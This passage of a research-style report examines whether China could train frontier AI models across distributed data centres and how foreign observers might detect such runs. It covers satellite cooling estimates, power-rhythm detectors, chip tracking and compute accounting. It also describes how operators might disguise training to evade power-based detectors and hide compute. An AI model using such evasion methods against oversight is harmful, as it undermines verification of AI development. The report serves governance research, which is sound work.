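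Other Chinese tests are smaller or less well documented. *GeoPipe* (2025) used 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips across three data centres. Purple Mountain Laboratories mentions that Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom ran a test over 1,500 km with mixed chips, but complains that such announcements disclose very few details. According to Huanqiu's *中国移动发布原创智算互联技术及全球首台百T级智算互联设备样机*, China Mobile has shown a prototype router that can handle 115.2 Tbit/s. China Mobile says the router would keep training across 100 km at over 98% of one cluster's efficiency. But 115.2 Tbit/s is the router's total throughput, not the capacity of a fibre route, and the prototype isn't yet part of the network.

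Even if all 1,024 of China Telecom's chips were H100s, they would be about a third of 1% of what the reference run needs.

### The 98% figure from the Future Network Test Facility

The boldest claim about distance concerns the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). It passed national acceptance in Nanjing on 3 December 2025, after more than a decade of planning and construction. The facility covers 40 cities with over 55,000 km of optical links. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes it as infrastructure for testing new kinds of network, so its performance doesn't show how well the ordinary connections between the hubs perform.

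According to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), Liu Yunjie, the engineer who leads the project, said at the opening that computing pooled across 2,000 km could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre with the same computing power. He also said that training a model with on the order of 100 billion parameters would take more than 500,000 rounds, at about 16 seconds each. That comes to about 93 days. Liu didn't say how many chips this would take or that anyone had completed such a run.

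The likely basis for the 98% is in the white paper that Purple Mountain Laboratories had published four months earlier. It describes a test on 24 Nvidia H20 chips, divided between clusters labelled Qingyang and Hangzhou, with more than 2,000 km of fibre between them. The model was an enlarged version of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, with 101 billion parameters. The engineers timed each round of training on one site and then on two:

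| Setting | One site | Two sites | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sequences per batch | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 89% |
| 30 sequences, with calculation and communication overlapping | 60.7 s | 64.4 s | 94% |
| 128 sequences per batch | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 98% |

The best result came from the larger batch. In a pipeline, some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch, and a larger batch spreads that idle time over more work. None of these times matches Liu's 16 seconds, so he may have been describing a later test with more chips.

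Based on the peak speeds used earlier, 24 H20s have less computing power than four H100s. At the speed the H20s reached in the test, training the model on a trillion tokens would have taken more than three years. The test therefore measured how fast the machines could run over a long link and did not produce a finished model.

The 98% efficiency also might not hold at a much larger scale. The tests used a single pipeline, and only the intermediate results passing between two neighbouring groups of layers had to cross the long link. By a rough calculation, this traffic was less than 1 Gbit/s in each direction. In the white paper's model of network demand, the bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of pipelines. The reference run would process about 19 million tokens a second. If each token produced 25,000 two-byte numbers at the crossing point, the link would have to carry nearly 8 Tbit/s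 each way.

The test does show that reserving capacity helps. CENI is a "deterministic" network, so it can guarantee a connection's bandwidth and delay even when other traffic is heavy. When the engineers added interfering traffic, the time for a round rose from 68 seconds to 171 without this protection, but only to 70 with it. On a link of only 400 Mbit/s, the round took 185 seconds.

At CENI's opening, engineers sent 72 terabytes of telescope data about 1,000 km from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours. That is close to 100 Gbit/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km*. Science and Technology Daily gives about 50 Gbit/s for the protected channel and 42 Gbit/s for an unprotected one, so the higher figure may combine the two. Either speed is far too low for conventional training of a trillion-parameter model,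 but 50 Gbit/s is about what low-communication training would need if the sites exchanged each piece of the model every 100 steps.

### Could the national network supply the links?

The ordinary network is getting faster, but perhaps not as quickly as the data centres are growing. Xinwen Lianbo reported in June 2026 that the fibre between east and west was struggling to keep up with computing capacity. Operators are laying new trunk cables, with 16 times the capacity of the previous generation, beside high-speed railways, including one between Xi'an and Chongqing. A training run split between two sites in the same western hub would avoid the busiest long-distance routes.

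At Hanso's leased-line price of 160,000 yuan a month for 1 Gbit/s, one connection with the 214 Gbit/s for low-communication training would cost about 34 million yuan ($5 million) a month, or about $17 million over 100 days. The 5 Tbit/s for conventional training would cost roughly $400 million over the same period. A large customer would surely pay less per unit, and the state carriers own much of the fibre.

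*GeoPipe* calls dedicated high-bandwidth links between data centres impractical because they cost too much and sit idle part of the time. This objection is strong for most companies but much weaker for a state determined to complete one large run, since the Huawei site at Horinger alone cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

Training on a mix of chips is harder. Google combined two generations of its own chips, some of which were 18% slower than others, and got about the same model quality without leaving the faster ones idle. Both generations came from one company, so the test is weaker evidence about combining Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software. Purple Mountain Laboratories added a few Chinese BI150 chips to its H20s and reported 95% efficiency, again on a tiny scale. Low-communication training may make such mixtures easier, because each site can use one type of chip and exchange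 only model parameters with the other sites.

Separate ownership makes training across sites harder even when the chips match. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that institutions keep their machines behind firewalls and that no single operator controls all the software. Each site also has its own queue, so half of a job can be left waiting for the other half to start. In the Purple Mountain test, another user took some of the chips before the job could begin, and the scheduler gave the option of displacing that user's work. A paying customer would probably object, and on the real network the owners might not allow it.

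Chip failures, on the other hand, favour splitting a large run. If each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 293,000 would have a failure about every 108 seconds. In Google's simulations of 300,000 chips with that failure rate, a single cluster that could shrink when chips failed and grow back afterwards spent 80% of its time on useful work. Eight separate groups spent 96%, because a failure in one did not stop the other seven.

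Google also tested whether a run could use spare chips as they became free. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and, to imitate idle capacity at night, added as many as twelve more groups for part of the run. With all twelve added, training used the same total computation but took 62% of the original time. This suggests that a developer could use China's off-peak capacity without stopping the whole run each morning, but only if suitable chips were free in large groups.

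### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

The requirements so far apply mainly to pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and the chips doing that don't need to combine updates with one another.

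A distant site can therefore receive a copy of the model, generate answers and send them back. The copy is large but travels mostly one way, and the answers are small. Ten million tokens at four bytes each come to 40 megabytes, which takes a third of a second to send at 1 Gbit/s.

*TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement with a 9-billion-parameter model, using sixteen chips in one data centre to train it and eight in another to generate answers. After an update, only two of the eight had to wait 2.5 seconds for the new version to arrive, and the others copied it from within their own data centre. A trillion-parameter model would take 160 seconds to send at 100 Gbit/s, but the distant chips could keep generating answers with the previous version during the transfer.

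Generation also suits weaker chips such as the H20 better than training does, and a site that only generates text doesn't have to hold the optimiser's records. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, similarly considers clusters of 10,000 advanced chips necessary for pretraining large models, but finds centres with a few hundred PFLOPS, equal to a few hundred H100s, sufficient for running models or adapting small ones.

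If half of the reference run's computation went to generating text for reinforcement learning, only about 147,000 H100-equivalents would need fast connections to one another. The other half could be spread over many smaller sites, as long as each site could hold a working copy of the model.

### How many sites could work as one today?

The best-supported estimate is that a pretraining run near the frontier would use two or three data centres. Purple Mountain Laboratories expects developers of such models to use no more than three, to limit complexity, and to prefer centres in the same city with the same owner and the same chips. Its engineers, whose own system is for small jobs, are judging what companies will choose to do, not what is technically possible. Their view fits the public tests, in which training across two nearby sites with terabit links lost very little speed.

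Two such sites would be enough for a slower version of the reference run. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Ulanqab campus and Huawei's site at Horinger together have the equivalent of about 204,000 H100s. Both use Huawei chips, and they are less than 200 km apart. If they averaged 40% of peak speed and lost another 5% to the connection, they would need about 150 days to complete 10^27 FLOP, or about 200 days at 30% of peak speed. However, the sites seem to have different users, and both would have to stop all other work.

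With low-communication training, a developer might be able to train one model across four to eight sites. Google has trained a model across four regions and has run the method with eight groups of chips, so the coordination works. A Chinese developer would still have to show that the method works for a model roughly a hundred times larger, on Huawei chips or a mixture of chips. It could have done so privately, since these experiments could be run without attracting much attention.

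Training across dozens of sites would be much more speculative. The memory requirement wouldn't rule it out if each site had thousands of chips, but every extra site would add an owner, a queue and a link to maintain, and the effect on model quality is unknown at that scale. For the next few years, a developer with access to dozens of data centres would do better to pretrain at the largest two or three and use the rest to generate text.

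## Can foreign observers find and measure the data centres?

Foreign observers could probably find any Chinese data centre large enough to do most of the reference run by itself, unless its builders worked hard to hide it. Measuring its computing power is harder. The most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site, Huawei's campus at Horinger, ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Open-source researchers have published such estimates for only a handful of sites, which together hold roughly a tenth of China's AI computing power. Much of the rest is probably in buildings that outsiders have noticed but not measured.

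### From a satellite image to a chip count

Researchers usually start with text and turn to satellite images once they know roughly where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media as the main leads. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings nearby from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

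The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres without a lead. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of Inner Mongolia once, an area of about 1.18 million square kilometres, would cost some $18 million. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to show land clearing and large new buildings but not rooftop equipment.

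Once researchers have the right place, they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Chinese substations often sit inside a plain rectangular building, so the cables coming out may be the only clue. Cooling is the most useful of the three because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to go somewhere. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates the IT power, meaning the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment:

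IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

This has worked well where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where the comparison figure was less certain, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

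Misidentifying the equipment can make an estimate badly wrong, though. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

The last step goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network)

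If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, analysts infer it from who owns the chips, what that company was buying and when the building opened. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), an entry about a data centre in Hebei province, shows how important it is to identify the chip correctly.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Likely chips | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | Ascend 910C and 910B | Huawei |
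| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | Ascend 910C | Possibly ByteDance |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 | Alibaba |

Zhangbei and Horinger have practically the same power, but Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei has only 40% of Horinger's computing capacity because it thinks Zhangbei holds Nvidia's weakened H20s. If that is right, an analyst who assumed that Zhangbei held Huawei chips would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 2.5. Who owns and uses a data centre is one of the main clues to its type of chip, but Epoch AI calls its identification of both the owner and the user at Ulanqab speculative.

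According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type and a site's power consumption from satellite images. Epoch AI's checks suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, but they were right about the type of chip, which analysts still have to work out from other evidence.

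### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Horinger had data centres long before it had AI chips. China Telecom began building one there in 2011, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, so a new building in the district isn't by itself a sign of AI. Huawei's campus came later and has West, South and North zones. Epoch AI has reconstructed its growth building by building:

| Date | Evidence | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
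|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing starts after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fans turning and cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2: local completion filing in September, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |
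| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6: under construction in August 2026 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Still photographs can show turning fans because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Water vapour is another sign that cooling equipment is running. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw what looked like vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had its towers by then but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as running at full capacity.

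Counting buildings alone would have given a misleading picture of the North zone. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three zones, but far fewer cooling towers in the North. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out.

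For the four finished buildings in the other two zones, their cooling model gave a capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI then assumed that equipment fills about 76% of the racks:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

Allowing for rounding, this total matches the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once Building 2 is running. Without Building 2, the total is 170 MW.

To estimate the number of chips from the power, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that chips start work four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an H100 (unrelated to the 76% occupancy), which brings the total to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

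The occupancy figure is one of the shakier assumptions. It is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, and Huawei's new AI buildings might be much fuller or emptier than that. If they were full, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% occupancy, close to the rack use reported for three other western clusters in May 2025, it would give about 43,000. Turning fans show that a building is producing heat, but not how many of its racks are in use.

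Cottier and Bye also note that the 910Cs at Horinger would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which they consider plausible. This is a weak check, since they based their assumption about which chips were there partly on the same sales estimates. Their 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents seems about as wide as it should be.

The estimate is still precise enough to judge whether Horinger could complete the reference run in 100 days. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have less than half the chips needed. But the estimate would be little help to an official trying to work out whether Huawei had made 50,000 more chips than expected.

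A new campus large enough for the reference run would probably be visible for at least a year before anyone could use it. Horinger's first building was working 20 months after land clearing began, and the campus took almost three years to reach 81,000 H100-equivalents. The first building at Ulanqab took about 15 months. Observers would have less warning if the chips went into an existing building.

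### How small a site could observers find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, found that satellites should reliably reveal data centres with more than about 10 megawatts of power, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres are hard to recognise from above.

The physical argument is fairly convincing. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and cooling towers are rare enough on buildings that small to stand out. A 1 MW site, enough for about 1,000 H100s, can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

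The empirical support is much thinner and comes from a single image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In its test, the classifier recognised every data centre larger than 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The test had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

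Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding every data centre in a country. A classifier run on images of all of China would produce false alarms, and someone would have to check each one.

The threshold favours observers of China because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. A 10 MW site would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio of computing to power, and only about 1,900 at Zhangbei's. Smuggled chips of Nvidia's newest generation would make computing easier to hide. By Parshall's figures, the most efficient of them need roughly half as much power per H100-equivalent as the H100, so a 10 MW site could hold around 15,000 H100-equivalents.

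A single site for the reference run would use more than 500 MW, over fifty times the threshold. Parshall calculates that even a 10^27 FLOP run spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s, assuming that they work continuously and use faster 8-bit arithmetic. With cooling, they would draw 32 MW, which is still well above the threshold. Two years is far longer than developers now consider worthwhile, but Parshall chose it for a world in which a treaty had slowed AI progress.

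These thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they say they are very uncertain about concealment. Even a site at the top of their range would have only about a third of the capacity the reference run needs.

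### Do untraced chips limit what could be hidden?

A hidden site can't contain more chips than its owner could have obtained, so Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to estimate its maximum size. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, they count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

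For China this limit is too loose to rule out much. If each of the 1.12 million chips matched an H100, they would be enough for almost four reference runs. The data only give a national total, so they don't show who owns the chips or which buildings they are in. A million H100s in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, so satellite images would rule out such a site long before the chip accounts did.

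Even when researchers can trace chips to a buyer, they may not know where the chips are. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among buyers using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the capital spending of large customers. These estimates can show that a company probably bought 500,000 chips, for example, without showing where 50,000 of them are.

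Production figures could be more useful if governments tracked each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Observers would then only have to look for chips that existed before the tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work because so few companies make advanced chips and the memory they need. Without China's cooperation, however, tracking would miss much of Huawei's production.

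### Could electricity meters reveal smaller sites?

Inside a country, electricity data can reveal far smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall studied groups of as few as 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, about the same as twenty American households. Such a group stands out on an ordinary meter because it runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In one sample of measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load that steady.

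Utilities can also compare the electricity entering a local power line with the total on its customers' meters. A difference larger than normal losses suggests that somebody is drawing unmetered power. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as his 16-chip group. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

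Chips behind the meter of a large factory are harder to find, and here Parshall relies on random inspections. In one example, a developer spreads a 10^26 FLOP run over 131 groups of 16 chips, hidden among 235,000 American sites large enough to mask them. Inspectors who visited 2,649 sites a year for two years would see about 2.25% of the total, and the chance of missing every group would be:

(1 − 0.0225)^131 ≈ 5%

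The inspectors would therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they recognised the chips. This number of inspections is manageable, since American workplace-safety officials already carry out about 30,000 a year.

None of this helps a foreign government much in China. State-owned companies run the Chinese grid, and a foreigner can't install a meter on a power line in Gansu or inspect a factory there at random. If Beijing wanted to hide a data centre, it could withhold or change the meter readings. Parshall limits his conclusion to the domestic case, where investigators can trust the measurements. His method would be more useful to Chinese officials looking for a company's undeclared cluster. It could help foreigners only under an agreement that gave them access to meters they trusted.

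Satellites need no permission from the country they pass over. Aircraft and drones take more detailed pictures, but they need access to the country's airspace. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a data centre is operating, but such flights would be difficult to arrange over Inner Mongolia.

### How much of China have researchers covered?

Public data covers very few of China's data centres, but coverage is growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that began with 13 large sites, all in the United States. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of the same data, showed only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributed this to the limits of open sources.

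The database had grown to 99 sites by the end of November, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. At least four of the sites in its directory are now Chinese: Horinger, Ulanqab, Zhangbei and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. The first three together hold about 236,000 H100-equivalents, a little under a tenth of the official national total for July. Wuhu probably adds at least as much as Horinger.

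The coverage is thin partly because Epoch AI started in the United States and gives priority to the largest data centres, most of which are American, though it now accepts smaller sites elsewhere to balance its coverage. It also warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. This is a bigger problem in China, where the SemiAnalysis survey counted more than 1,000 data centres with an average capacity of about 24 MW.

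Paper records are also less useful to researchers in China. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include their number and size, the address, the owner and the building plans. Local governments often put these documents online. China does publish some records, such as the completion filing at Horinger. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on projects that local authorities had authorised, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, outside the eight hubs. But the authorisations don't show whether the projects were built.

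Company claims need checking too. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found a picture, taken less than three weeks before the announcement, that showed unfinished foundations.

Nobody seems to have published a check like this for what may be China's largest AI data centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the developer Z.ai had built a one-gigawatt site and switched part of it on. At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for the reference run. But Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs and concluded that only Ulanqab and Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.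 Both accounts could be right if less than about a fifth of Z.ai's site was running at the time. Otherwise, either Bloomberg's source exaggerated or the search missed the site.

Commercial researchers have more information than the free databases. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its model to companies, so outsiders can't check its figures for individual Chinese sites as they can with Epoch AI's.

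The Chinese government's efforts to oversee AI data centres may unintentionally make them easier for foreign analysts to find. Liu reports in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers* that officials told leading technology companies to put new AI data centres in specific locations where the authorities could see more of their operations, and that companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licences. Concentrating new sites in known places would leave foreign analysts with a smaller area to search.

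### What might governments know?

Governments can use every method open to public researchers, and they can also intercept communications, break into computer networks and recruit people who have worked at a site. Human sources are probably most useful for large sites. A campus like Horinger takes years to build and needs construction crews, electricians, equipment suppliers and network engineers, any of whom might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so human sources are probably less useful there.

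It is not publicly known how well these methods work against Chinese data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. It is also unclear from outside whether anyone in the US government keeps a good count of China's AI chips. In ChinaTalk, Zakaria hoped that officials secretly maintained a credible estimate, which would make his own redundant.

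The US government's silence about hidden Chinese sites is also hard to interpret. American agencies may have found none, or found some and kept quiet to protect their sources. They may also have focused mostly on smuggling routes and chip factories, since export controls have given them more reason to look there.

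## Can foreign observers tell what a known data centre is computing?

Foreign observers usually can't tell what a known data centre is computing. They can often show that it is running and reasonably guess what kind of work its chips suit, but the evidence they can normally collect from outside doesn't show whether those chips are training one very large model. A fast power meter might detect training, though researchers have shown this only in simulations and on single chips. The meter would also have to be at the data centre, which would require China's consent.

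For the national network, this gap matters more than the difficulty of finding sites. The government has named the ten clusters, and companies advertise many of the campuses inside them. A secret training run there would most likely take place at a site that foreigners already know about.

### Heat and electricity

Training draws power differently from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of accelerators working at or near full power for days or months. From hour to hour, the site's load looks as steady as a large factory's, although its power can drop to 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast. Power use for inference rises and falls with user demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out that when millions of people open the same AI assistant at the start of the working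 day, the machines running it ramp up together. China has a single time zone, so demand for its chatbots should fall noticeably at night.

Infrared pictures from day and night might therefore show whether a campus cools down while its users sleep. Staying warm overnight would be weak evidence of a large training run, because the site could instead be training many small models or working through a backlog of documents. Reinforcement learning would make training even harder to identify, because the chips that generate text for it would look as if they were doing inference.

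*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a site's total computation from its energy use. It warns that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that detecting a particular training run may need more precise ones.

### The rhythm of a training run

Faster measurements can pick up a pattern that hourly ones miss. In conventional training, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange updates at once, and their power drops during the exchange. The cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm, which works as follows:

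1. A meter records the site's power for five minutes.
2. Software cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power rises and falls at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. The software looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame. It allows slow drift, because a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog.
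4. If that frequency stands out clearly enough, the detector reports training.

Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests constantly join and leave the queue. In the tests, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. It needed at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it caught only 33%. Xiamen requests hourly readings from its data centres, which would be 7,200 times too slow.

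At a 1% error rate, an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, because each day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that accumulates evidence over a whole day and falsely flags about one honest site in a thousand. They tried it on simulated operators who were disguising their training. The most effective disguise evaded detection in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long rule still detected 87% of the disguised runs.

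That disguise also meant the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. With the same increase, the reference run would need about 565,000 H100-equivalents instead of 293,000. But the 93% comes from an experiment on a model with only 30 million parameters, and the figure could be quite different for a frontier model.

The study's main weakness is that all its power recordings came from a computer model, because operators keep measurements of whole facilities private. The researchers had to invent the inference part of the model themselves. Some large batches of inference also have the rhythm that the detector recognises. If the reference run took about 3 seconds per step, as in the earlier trillion-parameter example, its rhythm would be roughly 0.33 cycles per second, just above the detector's lower limit. The researchers say that inspectors could search for slower rhythms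 by using longer frames.

Low-communication training probably wouldn't remove the signal. The sites rarely exchange updates, but the chips within each site still work in step, so a meter at any site should detect the rhythm. The study did not test this arrangement.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters. This is good evidence that the physical signal exists, but putting probes on individual chips would require even more access than putting one meter on a building.

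### How much computing could a meter miss?

An agreement that limited the size of training runs would require inspectors to measure how much computing took place, as well as what kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how well energy use can reveal this. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machines could do at full speed. Leaving aside overheads such as fans and idle chips, the energy record limits it to:

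β = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Here h is the fraction of the site's capacity that the declared work uses. Suppose h is 0.5, the declared work uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, and hidden work uses at least 0.8. Then β is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the inspectors can't rule out hidden work equal to a quarter of the site's capacity. The energy per operation is uncertain because it depends on things the meter doesn't measure, such as the numerical precision and the chip's voltage.

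Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a lower precision, at which the chips run faster. For one schedule the researchers examined, β was at least 0.41. It fell to 0.059 if inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted every other restriction in the study.

The reference run needs as many operations as 117,000 H100s could perform in 100 days at full speed. If the A100 results carried over to China's chips, the run could be hidden among about 285,000 H100-equivalents of monitored machines at a β of 0.41. At a β of 0.059, hiding it would take about 2 million, or 80% of the official national total for July. A meter alone is therefore a poor check for hidden computing, but a meter combined with re-running the work could be a fairly good one.

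### Purchases, cables and people

Procurement records are better evidence of what a site could do than of what it is doing. A contract for thousands of accelerators with very fast links between them suggests that the buyer expects to train large models. If Epoch AI is right that Alibaba's Zhangbei site holds Nvidia's weakened H20s, the site is more likely to be serving users than training a frontier model. But a cluster built for training can spend the next year on inference, and its purchase records would look the same.

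Network traffic would reveal little about a run at a single site, because the chips exchange their updates inside the premises. A run split between sites would be easier to detect. By the earlier estimates, training a trillion-parameter model this way might send between about 50 Gbit/s and several terabits per second over the link between them, in a regular pattern for months. Encryption would conceal the contents but not necessarily the volume or timing. The cable's operator could probably notice such a pattern, but in China the operator would usually be a state carrier, and foreign researchers can't monitor its lines. What intelligence agencies can see is not public.

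Insiders may be the best source of information about what a data centre is computing. A technician who replaces failed chips might know only the customer's name, but the engineers running a training job know exactly what it is. Governments can encourage such people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. It awarded three people a total of $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which had agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016.

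A Chinese engineer who reported a state-backed training run to a foreign government would be taking a much greater risk than a banker in New York. The authorities could also cut staff off from outsiders. Information still gets out, as it did recently in a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly described his company's Huawei chips.

Intercepted communications could reveal what a data centre is computing if an intelligence agency happened to collect the right message. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments can gather intelligence without the other side's consent, but that third parties have trouble checking it. A government that accused China of a secret training run might have to choose between exposing its source and asking other countries to trust its claim.

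A model's release is useful evidence, but it comes only after training is over, and a military model might never be released. Even after a release, outsiders may depend on the developer for key facts. Cunningham's estimate for LongCat 2.0, for example, used Meituan's own figure for the amount of training text.

Much of what outsiders know about specific Chinese training jobs, including Meituan's and the one at Ulanqab, comes from the participants' own announcements, and a developer that wanted to keep a job secret would not announce it.

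### Accounting for every chip-hour

Foreign observers could learn a good deal more if China cooperated. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the think tank RAND, divide inspection into two parts. Inspectors first check that the work an operator declares took place and complies with the rules. They then check for undeclared work at both known and hidden data centres.

Compute accounting is the method for known data centres. The operator records every job, how many chips it used and for how long. Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust to check that the register is accurate. They then add up the chip-hours of the verified jobs and compare the total with the site's capacity. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

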